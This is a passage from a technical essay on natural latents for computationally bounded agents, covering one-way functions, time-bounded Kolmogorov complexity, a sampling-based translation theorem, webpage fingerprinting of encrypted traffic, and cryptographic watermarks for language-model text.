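H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B | A) = H(B) + H(A | B).

With V-entropy the exchange fails. Let X1 = X and X2 = f(X) for the 256-bit permutation, let Λ be empty, and let Λ′ = f(X), which has efficient redundancy. The left side is 256 bits, because f(X) can be computed exactly from X1. The right side is 40 bits, because f(X) hardly helps to predict X. The empty latent leaves all 256 bits of f(X) uncertain, but if we made the exchange anyway, we would conclude that it leaves at most 40.

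In this case, measuring mediation in the other direction, by how much X1 helps to predict X2, gives an error of 256 bits, and the bound holds. With the commitments, the bound fails in both directions, because each observable saves at most 80 bits in predicting the other and both redundancy errors are zero, yet the empty latent leaves 256 bits of the common value undetermined.

After the exchange, the proof splits off the mediation error and bounds what remains:

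H(X1 | Λ, X2) − H(X1 | Λ, X2, Λ′) ≤ H(Λ′ | X2).

Under the weaker chain rule, learning Λ′ can't reveal more about X1 than there was left to learn about Λ′. This fails for pseudoentropy in the lossy function example, where the bit A has no entropy given Y, yet learning it removes 900 bits of pseudoentropy from X. But the step still holds under efficient redundancy. If an efficient algorithm computes Λ′ from X2, then any efficient observer that has X2 already has Λ′ as well, so learning it changes nothing.

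Krenn and colleagues note that the weaker rule does hold for some other computational entropies, including unpredictability entropy, which measures how unlikely an efficient algorithm is to guess X. Switching to it would not make the proof work, because the exchange still fails: f(X) is easy to guess from X, but X is hard to guess from f(X). A theorem for bounded agents has to avoid the exchange and follow the predictions of Λ′ directly.

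### Natural latents as short descriptions

*A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar*, a forum post by Wentworth and Lorell, restates natural latents in terms of description length instead of probability. In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink on another table, the bartender points to a drawing of it on the menu, and the customer gets the expected drink. Both are ideal Solomonoff predictors, and the puzzle is how they come to agree on what counts as the same kind of drink after so little communication.

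The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(x | y) is the length when the program also receives y. A string λ mediates between x1 and x2 if, given λ, the shortest program for both is about as long as separate programs for each. It is redundant if K(λ | x1) and K(λ | x2) are both small. No distribution appears in these conditions, so they can apply to one pair of strings that occurs only once. The proof of Theorem 1 carries over because complexity has its own strong chain rule, the symmetry of information:

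K(x, y) ≈ K(y) + K(x | y) ≈ K(x) + K(y | x),

with errors that grow only logarithmically with the length of the strings.

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on running time, so it treats the constructions just as entropy does. The million-bit string W has a complexity of about 128 bits plus the length of the generator's program. The measure Kᵗ, which limits programs to t steps, is about as low because the generator is fast. A short, fast program lowers Kᵗ even if nobody could find it.

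Kᵗ gives two different values for the information shared by the two halves of a generator's output, depending on the calculation. Ignoring the length of the generator's program, each half has a complexity of 128 bits, and so does the pair. Adding the complexities of the halves and subtracting that of the pair suggests that they share 128 bits. But suppose t allows about 2⁴⁰ runs of the generator. A program that is given X1 and must print X2 can store 88 bits of the seed and search for the other 40, and if no attack beats searching, no such program can be noticeably shorter. So X1 shortens the description of X2 from 128 bits to 88, which suggests that the halves share 40 bits. With entropies, both calculations would give 128 bits.

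### Symmetry of information and one-way functions

Kolmogorov suggested studying symmetry of information for time-bounded programs as early as the 1960s. The usual proof of symmetry relies on an exhaustive search, so it doesn't apply to time-bounded programs. In the 1990s Longpré and Mocas, and Longpré and Watanabe, proved that if time-bounded symmetry holds, one-way functions do not exist. They left open whether the converse is true.

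Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023), in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, proved an equivalence. It uses a variant of Kᵗ called pKᵗ, in which everyone shares a random string of t bits. The value pKᵗ(x) is the smallest k such that, for at least two-thirds of these random strings, some program of at most k bits uses the string to print x within t steps. The theorem says that infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist if and only if the following holds. For every efficiently samplable family of distributions over pairs of n-bit strings, and every polynomial q, there is a polynomial p such that

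pKᵗ(x, y) ≥ pKᵗ(x | y) + pKᵗ(y) − log t

with probability at least 1 − 1/q(n), for every computable time bound t(n) ≥ p(n) and all sufficiently large n. An infinitely-often one-way function need only be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths.

The theorem covers typical pairs from sources that an efficient program can sample, not every individual pair. It also allows an error of log t bits. For ordinary Kᵗ, it holds only under a further assumption about replacing random bits with deterministic computation. For rKᵗ, a variant in which the program can use random bits, Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues proved an equivalence only for one-way functions that resist attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima, 2024) extended the rKᵗ result to standard one-way functions.

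If one-way functions do not exist, then according to Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima, K, pKᵗ and rKᵗ are approximately equal, for suitable polynomial time bounds, on most strings from any samplable source. An efficient algorithm could also find nearly shortest programs for printing x from y. The algorithmic version of Theorem 1 should then hold for bounded observers on typical data, with logarithmic errors. So for data that an efficient process could have produced, the counterexamples largely depend on one-way functions, because without them the gap between bounded and unbounded descriptions would mostly disappear.

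### Random content and structure

Finzi and colleagues want a measure that, unlike Kᵗ, treats pseudorandom strings as random. They consider programs that both sample from a distribution and evaluate its probabilities within a time limit T. For a random variable X, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

its own length plus its average log loss. They call the length of the best program the epiplexity of X, a measure of the structure in the data, and the remaining loss its time-bounded entropy.

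Suppose a generator outputs n bits, and efficient tests can distinguish its output from random strings with an advantage of at most ε. The output's polynomial-time entropy is then provably between n − 2 − nε and n + c bits, where c is a constant, and its epiplexity is at most c + nε. With a million output bits and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the entropy is at least about 999,998 bits, and there is almost no structure to learn. The proof turns any model that predicts the output too well into a test, which checks whether the model gives a string an unusually high probability.

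The measures assign the following numbers of bits to two million-bit halves grown from a 128-bit seed, ignoring constants:

| Measure | One half | Both halves | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity | 128 | 128 | 128 or 40 |
| Pseudoentropy | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Time-bounded entropy | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |

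Time-bounded entropy fits the bounded observer well here, but it also violates the strong chain rule. Finzi and colleagues prove that if f is a one-way permutation, X is uniform and Y = f(X), then for every constant c

H(X | Y) + H(Y) > H(Y | X) + H(X) + c log n

once n is large enough, where H is now polynomial-time entropy. The terms H(X) and H(Y) nearly cancel, since both variables are uniform, and H(Y | X) is at most a constant. H(X | Y) must be large because sampling from a good model of X given Y would invert f. For the idealised 256-bit permutation and an observer with 2⁴⁰ guesses, the two sides without the logarithm are about 472 and 256 bits.

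They also show that Bayes' rule can fail for an efficient model. Suppose the model fits X, predicts f(X) from X almost perfectly, and also predicts X from f(X). Then for some input, the joint probability computed starting from X differs from the one computed starting from f(X) by a factor that outgrows any fixed power of n. This is awkward for natural latents because Wentworth and Lorell give each agent a single joint distribution and move freely between its conditional probabilities. A bounded agent that relies on efficient predictors in both directions may have no such distribution, whichever measure of information we use.

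Finzi and colleagues criticise V-entropy because it limits the time needed to make a prediction but not the time needed to find the predictor. They prefer one time limit for training and prediction together. In their formal definition, though, a program can skip training by containing the finished model, which makes the program longer. Suppose two senders use the same pair of 128-bit keys for many secrets. Including those keys makes a program 256 bits longer but saves a million bits on every pair of ciphertexts, so the definition selects a program that contains them, although no eavesdropper could find it. Finzi and colleagues' proof that epiplexity can grow without limit likewise compares shorter programs with one that stores a secret key. To describe the eavesdropper correctly, we have to treat the keys as random too, so that no single program contains the right ones.

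Epiplexity also draws a different distinction from the one a natural latent draws. The serial number on two copies of a certificate is a natural latent, but under epiplexity it is random content, and the only structure is the short instruction to print the same number twice.

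## A translation theorem for bounded agents

The entropy proof of Theorem 1 fails for bounded observers because it replaces what X1 reveals about a latent with what the latent reveals about X1. Another proof avoids this step if Bob can generate observations from his latent. He samples an X1 that fits his latent and reads it as Alice would. For example, if the observations are two copies of a certificate and Bob knows the text, he can print a new copy and read from it whatever Alice reads from hers.

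### Drawing an observation and reading it

Let Alice's latent be Λ_A = f1(X1) = f2(X2), where f1 and f2 are efficient. Bob's latent Λ_B mediates between X1 and X2, and he has an efficient algorithm D that takes a value λ of his latent and draws X1 from its distribution given λ. Alice and Bob agree on the observables. Bob translates with

T(λ) = f1(D(λ)).

If the conditions hold exactly, T is always right. By Theorem 1, f1(X1) has a single value with probability 1 given λ. Bob's draw has the same distribution given λ as the real X1, so applying f1 to it gives the same value. The translation takes one draw and one evaluation of f1. X2 has to determine Alice's latent, but nobody has to use f2 to compute the latent from X2.

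In the approximate case, Bob's latent leaves something open about Alice's. Let p(v) be the probability, given λ, that Λ_A = v. Bob's draw is independent of the real X1 given λ, so his translation matches Alice's latent with probability Σ p(v)². This sum is the average of p(Λ_A), which we can write as 2 to the power log₂ p(Λ_A). By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so

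Σ p(v)² ≥ 2^(−H(Λ_A | Λ_B = λ)).

Averaging over λ and applying the inequality again gives

P[T(Λ_B) = Λ_A] ≥ 2^(−H(Λ_A | Λ_B)).

If Bob's latent leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about Λ_A, he guesses Λ_A correctly at least 93% of the time, but with one bit of uncertainty he may be right only half the time. Since X1 determines Λ_A exactly, Theorem 1 bounds this uncertainty by ε_med + ε_red.

In Carol's coin example, suppose Alice's latent is the majority in the first 1,000 flips and Bob's is the bias. Bob simulates 1,000 flips with that bias and takes the majority. Given the bias, Alice's majority has about 0.041 bits of entropy, so the bound guarantees at least 97.2% agreement. The normal approximation gives 98.2%. If Bob instead named the likelier side, agreement would rise to 98.7%. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) cites a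 general result that guessing an unknown by sampling from its distribution given the evidence at most doubles the smallest possible error. Here sampling raises the error from 1.3% to 1.8%.

### Mediators that only pass efficient tests

Suppose now that Bob's latent mediates only by indistinguishability. Let η be the probability that f1(X1) and f2(X2) differ, and let δ be the largest advantage of any efficient test. Replace X1 with Bob's draw and leave X2 alone. Given Λ_B, the draw and X2 are independent and each has the right distribution, so the triple

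(Λ_B, D(Λ_B), X2)

is distributed exactly like the redrawn version in the definition of mediation by indistinguishability.

One efficient test checks whether f1 applied to the first observable equals f2 applied to the second. Real data pass with probability 1 − η, so the redrawn version must pass with probability at least 1 − η − δ. The redrawn version passes only when T(Λ_B) = f2(X2). Bob's translation therefore differs from what Alice reads in X2 with probability at most η + δ, and from what she reads in X1 with probability at most 2η + δ. This time f2 has to be efficient, because it is part of the test.

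D can be imperfect too, as long as no efficient test distinguishes the triple above from the real (Λ_B, X1, X2). This requirement covers both mediation and sampling. It resembles the decorrelator of Haitner and colleagues, which works for single bits.

If Bob's latent is empty, as it is for an eavesdropper with two encryptions of one secret, his draw is independent of the actual data. Alice's latent must then be nearly constant for his draw to match it nearly always. So when two observables look independent to bounded observers, any latent those observers can read from both must be nearly constant.

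The same method relaxes Agreement on Observables, which Theorem 2 requires to hold exactly. Suppose Bob's latent mediates exactly in his own model, he can efficiently infer it from X1 and X2, and no efficient test distinguishes his model's observables from the real ones with advantage above δ. Comparing f1(X1) with f2(X2) is an efficient test, so within Bob's model his translation fails with probability at most η + δ. Inferring the latent, translating it and comparing the result with f2(X2) is also efficient, so on real data the translation fails with probability at most η + 2δ.

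Bob can therefore translate any latent that Alice can read efficiently from both observables, even if he believes that a generator's output is truly random and his model diverges from hers by almost two million bits. The bound does not help with tiny mixtures. In the example of the probably working and probably broken channel, a quick test tells the two models apart almost perfectly, so δ is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

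Mediation by prediction leads to a translator more directly, if we require it for every efficiently computable function of X2. A predictor that sees X1 can predict f2(X2) correctly by computing f1(X1), so some efficient predictor that sees only Λ_B must do nearly as well. If also seeing X1 would lower that predictor's log loss by at most 0.1 bits, a draw from its predictions is right at least 93% of the time, by the inequality above. But this mediation assumption is very close to the conclusion. The advantage of the sampling condition is that Bob, without knowing anything about Alice's latent, can check whether his model generates observations.

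### A mediator that cannot generate observations

The theorem needs the sampling condition. Let S be a random string, and let each observable contain a legible copy of S and some independent noise. Alice's latent is S and Bob's is f(S), where f is a one-way permutation. Bob's latent determines Alice's and mediates exactly, but an efficient translator from his to hers would efficiently invert f. Bob also can't efficiently sample an X1 from his latent, because every X1 consistent with it contains S. The digest of a certificate fails in the same way.

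Although Bob's choice of latent looks strange here, the same situation arises in key agreement, where the transcript mediates and no eavesdropper can compute a matching bit from it.

The published arguments closest to the translation argument are attacks on key agreement. *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008) studies protocols whose only resource is an idealised random function that everyone can query. In Merkle's 1974 protocol, Alice picks 10n random numbers between 1 and n² and publishes the function's value for each, and Bob does the same. Some value almost certainly appears in both lists, and the number that produced it becomes the key. An eavesdropper, Eve, has to try about n²/2 numbers to find it.

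Barak and Mahmoody prove that no protocol of this kind can do better than a quadratic gap, up to a constant. They build on an attack by Impagliazzo and Rudich in which Eve repeatedly draws a random execution of one party that fits everything she knows, and makes the queries that occur in it. Eventually she has probably made every query that Alice and Bob have in common. What the two parties know is then almost independent given what Eve knows, so her knowledge approximately mediates between them. Since the key is a function of either party's knowledge, Eve can draw one more execution and read the key from it.

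A proof in *Towards the Impossibility of Imperfectly Complete Key Agreement in the QROM* (2026), which concerns parties who can make quantum queries, ends with the same step, in which the keys become conditionally independent and Eve can therefore guess Bob's. Barak and Mahmoody limit the number of Eve's queries but not her other computation, and she may need a great deal of it to sample the executions. With roughly 10¹⁸ queries, Eve can break a protocol that takes a billion queries to run, but only if she can do this sampling. The older bound allowed for 10⁵⁴ queries.

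### Translation without redundancy

In Theorem 2 the guarantee holds if and only if Alice's latent is natural. For bounded agents, the "only if" half fails. Let X2 = f(X1) for a one-way permutation f, and let Alice's latent be X1. Nobody can feasibly compute it from X2, so efficient redundancy fails. Now let Bob use any mediator from which he can efficiently draw X1. Given his latent, X1 and f(X1) are independent. But f(X1) determines X1, so they can be independent only if X1 has just one possible value. Bob's draw must then be X1 itself. Alice's latent translates from every such mediator, even though it isn't efficiently redundant. (Mediators by indistinguishability do no worse, because checking whether x2 = f(x1) is an efficient test.)

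Wentworth and Lorell's proof of this half takes X2 as Bob's latent. X2 still mediates, but Bob can't sample X1 from it without inverting f, so X2 fails the sampling condition.

Their proof works again if we can efficiently sample each observable given the other. Bob may then use either X1 or X2 as his latent, so Alice's guarantee requires an efficient translator from each, which is what efficient redundancy means. The photocopies meet this condition, and so do the two batches of die rolls, because we can draw a plausible bias given the first batch and then simulate the second with that bias. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* builds its latent from these draws. Efficient redundancy is necessary and sufficient for the guarantee whenever a bounded observer can carry out that construction on the two observables.

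A particular translation doesn't always require sampling. For example, if each observable contains a name and a certificate, and Bob's latent is the name together with the certificate's digest, he can't produce a matching observation, but he can still tell Alice the name.

### Agents of unequal power

In one example, the two variables are the halves of a generator's output, each with a visible label B. Alice is bounded, and her natural latent is B. Bob is unbounded, and his is B together with the 128-bit seed K. To translate his latent into Alice's, Bob can run the generator on K, attach B to the first half, and read the label as Alice would, or he can just drop K. Alice can't translate B into Bob's latent, because B is independent of K and her best guess at K is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

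This asymmetry is general. If a weaker agent can compute a latent from both observables, any true mediator in the stronger agent's model determines that latent, and the stronger agent can compute it if able to sample, as an unbounded agent always is. The stronger agent's latents have no similar guarantee, because the weaker agent's latent may pass only weak tests of mediation, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply to such a latent.

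It also matters whether Alice or Bob does the sampling. If Bob gives Alice his latent untranslated, she has to sample the observation herself. She can do this from K because the generator is fast, but she can't recover S from f(S), although an unbounded Bob could have done so before replying.

The two agents may have learned from different data. A reader commenting on *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a forum post about uses for the theory, points out that AI systems can learn from variables that tell humans very little. The reply is that the theory only requires the agents to agree in their predictions about two parts of the world, and they may disagree about everything else. If the agents are bounded, even their predictions about those two parts may agree only on the tests they can run.

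Wentworth and Lorell conclude that either of two agents, such as a human and an AI system, can make its concepts translatable into the other's by using natural latents. This conclusion is too strong for agents of unequal computing power. If the human is the weaker agent, a human concept that people can work out from either of two separate parts of the world translates to an AI system whose latents mediate between those parts and can generate observations of them. The AI system's natural latents translate to people only if people can work them out too.

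This affects the claim, which Chan, Lang and Jenner identify in Wentworth's programme, that general-purpose minds can in principle learn all natural abstractions, so those of future AI systems should not be "fundamentally alien" to us. They caution that larger systems may track more detail than human cognition can deal with. The seed K is alien to Alice because she can't discover it, not because it is too detailed. It has only 128 bits, and if someone tells her what it is, she can confirm it and use it immediately. Chan, Lang and Jenner's standard of easy translation therefore needs to specify a direction when the agents differ in power.

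### Which models can sample

If a model generates the latent first and then the observables, we can sample observables given the latent by running the model forwards, like rolling a die after picking its bias. If the latent is a summary computed from the observables, such as a digest, sampling observables given the latent means running that computation backwards.

Some latents make it easy to sample one observable but not the other. In the main example of *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network. A researcher finds activations, the network's internal numbers, which mediate between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred. The post concludes that these activations must approximately encode the bias. If the network can continue the list from them, the researcher can extract the bias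 by generating continuations and counting how often each number appears. When the true chance of a six is 25%, one continuation of a hundred rolls gives it to within about 4 percentage points, and a hundred continuations give it to within about 0.4. Reconstructing the first hundred rolls from the activations might be much harder, but the researcher doesn't need to, because Alice can infer her latent, the bias, from either set of rolls.

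It is not enough for an agent to generate whole observations quickly, because it may still be unable to quickly sample the rest of an observation given part of it. Diffusion models, which make images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps, are also used for this second task when they fill in missing parts of an image. Gupta and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, there are distributions that a diffusion model samples quickly but for which every algorithm for sampling the missing parts given the visible ones takes more than polynomial time.

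Gupta and colleagues start from the pair (s, f(s)), where s is random and f is one-way. Generating the pair is easy, but completing it from f(s) means inverting f. The pair alone may be hard for a diffusion model to learn, so they hide each bit of f(s) in a coordinate that takes values on a closely spaced grid, which is shifted by half a step or not depending on the bit. Moderate noise blurs out the grid, which keeps the early denoising steps simple. The result concerns the worst case, and they acknowledge that heuristic methods for filling in images have shown promise in practice.

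Brute force works for a small latent. Bob can sample his latent and the observables together until the latent matches the value he has, then keep the X1 from that sample. A value of probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, and the average of 1/p over all values, weighted by probability, is exactly the number of possible values. A latent with a million values needs about a million attempts, but a 128-bit latent can need 2¹²⁸. According to Gupta and colleagues, this method is close to the best possible in general if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert.

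Whether bounded agents can always sample depends only on whether one-way functions exist. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) describes a seemingly weaker kind of function, called distributional one-way, for which it is hard to draw a uniformly random input that gives a particular output. Impagliazzo and Luby showed that if ordinary one-way functions don't exist, distributional ones don't either. As *Average-Case Complexity* states their result, an efficient algorithm could then draw a nearly uniform input for most outputs of any efficiently computable function.

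We can treat Bob's model as a function from random bits to a latent and two observables. If there were no one-way functions, he could draw random bits that produce the latent he has, run the model on them, and keep X1. Every efficient model would then approximately satisfy the sampling condition for typical latents. If one-way functions exist, some efficient models violate it, including the one that produces s and f(s).

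### Knowing what Alice reads

The translator T contains f1, so Bob has to know how Alice reads her latent from an observation. If he doesn't, he can send her the X1 he has drawn and let her read her latent from it. Neither needs to understand the other's latent, but they have to repeat this for every translation, and the message is as long as an observation.

Bob may be unable to learn the translation from examples, even if a fast translator exists. He can generate as many pairs of latents and observations as he likes, and Alice can label them. Suppose Bob's latent is the 30-digit serial number on a certificate, and he can print a certificate from it. Alice encrypts the serial number with AES, a standard cipher for 128-bit blocks, under a key that only she knows, and uses the result as her latent. With her key, she can compute this latent from either copy of the certificate and decrypt it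 to predict what the other copy contains. The cipher with Alice's key built in is an efficient translator. But if AES is as secure as cryptographers believe, a million labelled examples won't help Bob translate the next serial number.

So the theorem guarantees less than a learner would want. In a review of *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the theory, a reader hopes for results about "some bounded agent design" that observes a well-understood source with enough computing power. Such results would have to cover how agents acquire their latents and translators, not only whether fast ones exist. Efficient sampling makes part of the learning easier because Bob can show Alice examples of what he means, but he still needs her to tell him what she sees in them.

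## Encrypted traffic and watermarked text

Systems closely related to two of the constructions are in everyday use. Web servers send the same page to different visitors encrypted under different keys, and some chatbots use a single secret key to help choose the words in all their answers.

### One page under two session keys

When two people open the same page over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, each browser agrees on a fresh session key with the server. The server then encrypts the page separately for each visitor. An eavesdropper who records both transmissions observes the encrypted copies X1 and X2, and the page is the secret S. According to HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 survey of the web, most requests use ciphers in Galois Counter Mode. Such a cipher encrypts a running counter under the session key and XORs the resulting pseudorandom string with the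 page. Each encrypted copy therefore has the form S XOR G(k), plus a tag that exposes tampering.

Only the server can decrypt both transmissions of the page, because it holds both keys. Each visitor holds one key, and the eavesdropper holds neither.

The web is closer to the exact version of the construction in that an unbounded observer who saw the start of a connection could compute its session key. Browser and server usually agree on this key by exchanging Diffie–Hellman values in public, and those values determine the key, which removes the redundancy error of 128 bits. A large quantum computer could also compute the key, so many sites have added a second key exchange that should withstand one. Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites, and TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports from Cloudflare's data that 57.3% of requests on it used such protection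 between July and September 2026.

The fit is looser in other respects. Most pages are public, so the eavesdropper may already have a copy of the whole site and not know only which page the visitors chose. If a site has 100 equally popular pages, the two transmissions share log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long the pages are. They share millions of bits only if the content itself is new to the observer, as when two colleagues open the same confidential report. Servers also adapt pages to the visitor. A visitor's name in the corner affects only one copy, like the specks on a photocopy, but two visitors on the same day may also see the same advertisement, so their copies share something that doesn't come from the page they requested.

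Almost all web traffic is now encrypted, although the exact share depends on which requests are counted. HTTP Archive, which crawls websites automatically, reports that 98.8% of mobile requests are encrypted. In Cloudflare's traffic, 95.1% of requests were encrypted in the third quarter of 2026, but bots made more than a third of the requests. Of the requests from people, 98.6% were encrypted in the four weeks to 14 July, according to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

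### The latent that encryption leaves visible

Encrypted traffic differs most from the construction in that encryption hides what a server sends but not how much it sends, or when. Suppose for simplicity that the packet sizes depend only on the page. The eavesdropper can then read them from either transmission. If both pages were replaced with random data in packets of the same sizes, no efficient test could detect the change. The list of sizes is therefore a natural latent for the eavesdropper, playing the same role as the visible label B on the two halves of a generator's output. Unlike the label, which was independent of the seed, the sizes are a function of the hidden page.

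For a public site this small latent can be enough to identify the page, because the eavesdropper can load every page beforehand and record its pattern. Cebere, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting*, tested how well this works. They saved 100 pages from each of five sites (Amazon, the BBC, Reddit, Udemy and Wikipedia) and replayed each page 500 times between their own client and server. They trained five machine-learning models on about 400 loads of each page to identify the page from the sizes, timing and direction of the packets. They then tested the models on the remaining loads.

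On every site, more than one model reached a macro-F1 score of at least 0.9. This score balances missed pages against false matches; random guessing would give about 0.01 and perfect identification 1. For Wikipedia, much of the evidence came from the number and sizes of the images. The ordered list of server names that a browser contacted was much less informative, giving a score of 0.74 on Reddit and at most 0.10 on the other four sites.

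The conditions behind these results favor the eavesdropper. The visitor always chose from a fixed set of 100 pages, the models had examples of all of them, and the replays left out much of the variation of the live web. Cebere and colleagues say this setting gives an upper bound on an attacker's accuracy.

We can restate the result in bits. If a model names 90% of loads correctly, Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty about the page to

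0.47 + 0.1 × log₂ 99 ≈ 1.13 bits,

so the pattern supplies at least 5.5 of the 6.6 bits. Two loads of the same page also lead the model to the same correct answer at least 80% of the time. The choice of page is then an approximate natural latent that an efficient observer can compute from packet sizes and timing, although the ciphertext itself still looks like noise. Having named a public page, the eavesdropper can open it and read it. With the confidential report, the eavesdropper learns little more than its length, which takes at most 20 bits to state for a file of up to a megabyte.

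How much stays visible depends on the defences used. Cebere and colleagues also tried splitting requests, adding dummy traffic and delaying packets. With defences in the browser, they estimate that an attacker would still have at least 26 plausible pages out of 100 to choose from on four of the five sites. That would shrink the visible latent from 6.6 bits to at most about 1.9, though they warn that their estimators may miss some of the leakage. *DoHFuse* (2026), a study of encrypted requests for website addresses, finds that the timing of bursts and gaps still identifies websites after padding and encryption have obscured the packet sizes.

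### A key in place of dice

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random number determines which one it outputs. A watermark can replace this random number.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) first turns the choice of each token into a series of binary choices. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so 17 binary digits are enough to name one. Suppose the model gives the next digit a 70% chance of being 1. The program draws a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then outputs 1 if u is at most 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

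Now let a pseudorandom function supply u. This is an efficient function with a secret key whose outputs look like independent random numbers to anyone without the key. It exists if and only if one-way functions do. Each digit still appears to be 1 with a probability of 70%, but someone with the key can recompute u and check whether the text follows it. The detector gives each digit a score of ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. For text that has nothing to do with the key, the average score is exactly 1. For watermarked text it is

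1 + 0.69 × H,

where H is the entropy of the choice in bits. A fair choice scores 1.69 on average, and a choice that was 99% certain scores about 1.06. The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model, only the text and the key.

An observer could detect this simple version by repeating a question, because the model would give the same answer every time if the numbers depended only on a digit's position. Christ and colleagues therefore have the model begin each answer with real random choices and track how improbable the text is, in bits. When the total reaches λ bits, where λ is also the length of the key, the opening becomes an extra input to the pseudorandom function. Two answers almost never have the same opening, so each gets its own numbers. The text doesn't mark where the opening ends, so the detector tries every possible place.

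The watermark is undetectable in the cryptographic sense, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even if the tester chooses the prompts and submits as many as time allows. An answer the model was nearly certain to give can't carry the watermark, because changing it would be detectable.

With this guarantee, detecting the watermark requires a long text. The detector reports a watermark when the total score for n digits exceeds n by more than λ√n. If λ is 128 and the text has three bits of entropy per token, each token adds about 2.1 to the excess on average. With 17 digits per token, the excess passes the threshold only after about 64,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. Christ and colleagues list finding a more efficient scheme as an open problem.

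### What the answers share

Let X1 and X2 be two long answers from such a model to unrelated prompts. They share many features that anyone can see, such as the language and the model's habits and beliefs, and they also share the key. Given the model, the prompts and the key, the answers are independent, because each has its own random opening and the key determines the rest.

An unbounded observer who knows the model and the prompt can recover the key from either answer. As with a generator's seed, about 150 bits of entropy after the opening are enough to identify a 128-bit key. At three bits per token, the opening and continuation together take fewer than 100 tokens. As in the example of a pseudorandom seed with a visible label, the unbounded observer's natural latent therefore includes the key, which affects everything the model writes, while a bounded observer finds that the model alone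 accounts for everything the answers share.

The key's owner differs from the server that holds two session keys, because the owner already knows the watermarking key and learns nothing about it from two answers. The owner can, however, infer whether a text is marked. Suppose a company watermarks the output of only some of its machines, and X1 and X2 come from the same machine. Whether that machine's output is marked is then a one-bit natural latent, which the owner can compute from either answer and an outsider can't compute at all. Christ and colleagues note that the owner could publish the key without changing the quality of the text. Everyone could then compute the bit.

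### Codewords that look random

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) gives another way to supply the random choices. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. The codewords of a pseudorandom code also look like random strings to any efficient observer without the key.

The model uses a fresh codeword for each answer and biases its output towards it. If the next digit should be 1 with probability 70%, the model outputs 1 whenever the codeword has a 1, and outputs 1 with probability 40% when the codeword has a 0. Since the codeword looks like fair coin tosses, the average is the required 70%. But the text agrees with the codeword in 80% of such places instead of half, so the whole text is a noisy copy of the codeword, and the key holder can decode it without needing a random opening.

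Known constructions rest on a more specific assumption than the existence of one-way functions, namely that learning parity with noise is hard. This is the subset-parity problem with some of the answers wrong. If all the answers are correct, ordinary linear algebra finds the hidden subset quickly, but errors seem to make finding it infeasible. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still cites a strong form of this assumption, sub-exponential hardness, as the basis for pseudorandom codes.

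Other work has extended the definition. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, 2024) prove that Christ and Gunn's codes tolerate errors that depend on codewords seen earlier. They also define a version with a public encoding key, so anyone can produce codewords but only the owner of the decoding key can read them. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) states the definition for codes whose alphabet is a whole vocabulary instead of two digits. A code that carries a message also enlarges the hidden latent, because the answers can share the message as well as the key.

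### Watermarks in use

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built for a working chatbot. To choose a token, the program hashes the previous four tokens together with the key. The hash gives every token in the vocabulary a series of pseudorandom scores of 0 or 1. The program then draws candidates from the model's own distribution and holds a knockout tournament among them. The first score decides the first round, the second score decides the second, and so on, with ties broken at random. The experiments generally used 30 rounds.

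A detector with the key recomputes the scores and averages them. Unmarked text averages one half. In a match between two different tokens, the winner scores 1 unless both tokens score 0, so the winner's average score is three-quarters.

The guarantee is weaker than undetectability. In the version that Google deployed, a single answer has the same distribution as it would without the watermark, averaged over all possible keys, but the joint distribution of several answers can differ. Whenever the same four tokens appear in different answers, the scores are the same and favour the same continuations. If two continuations are equally likely and the first round favours one of them, its probability rises from 50% to 75%, and later rounds tend to push the choice closer to certainty. Someone who could ask for the same passage many times might therefore notice a lack of variety. Dathathri and colleagues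 acknowledge some loss of diversity between answers. They offer a stricter setting that remembers contexts across several answers, but it requires more computation and makes the watermark harder to detect.

Users rated Gemini's answers about the same with and without the watermark. In Google's comparison of about 20 million answers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which is within chance. Rating an answer is a much weaker test than those a cryptographer would allow, so this result is good evidence that the watermark preserves quality but little evidence that it is undetectable.

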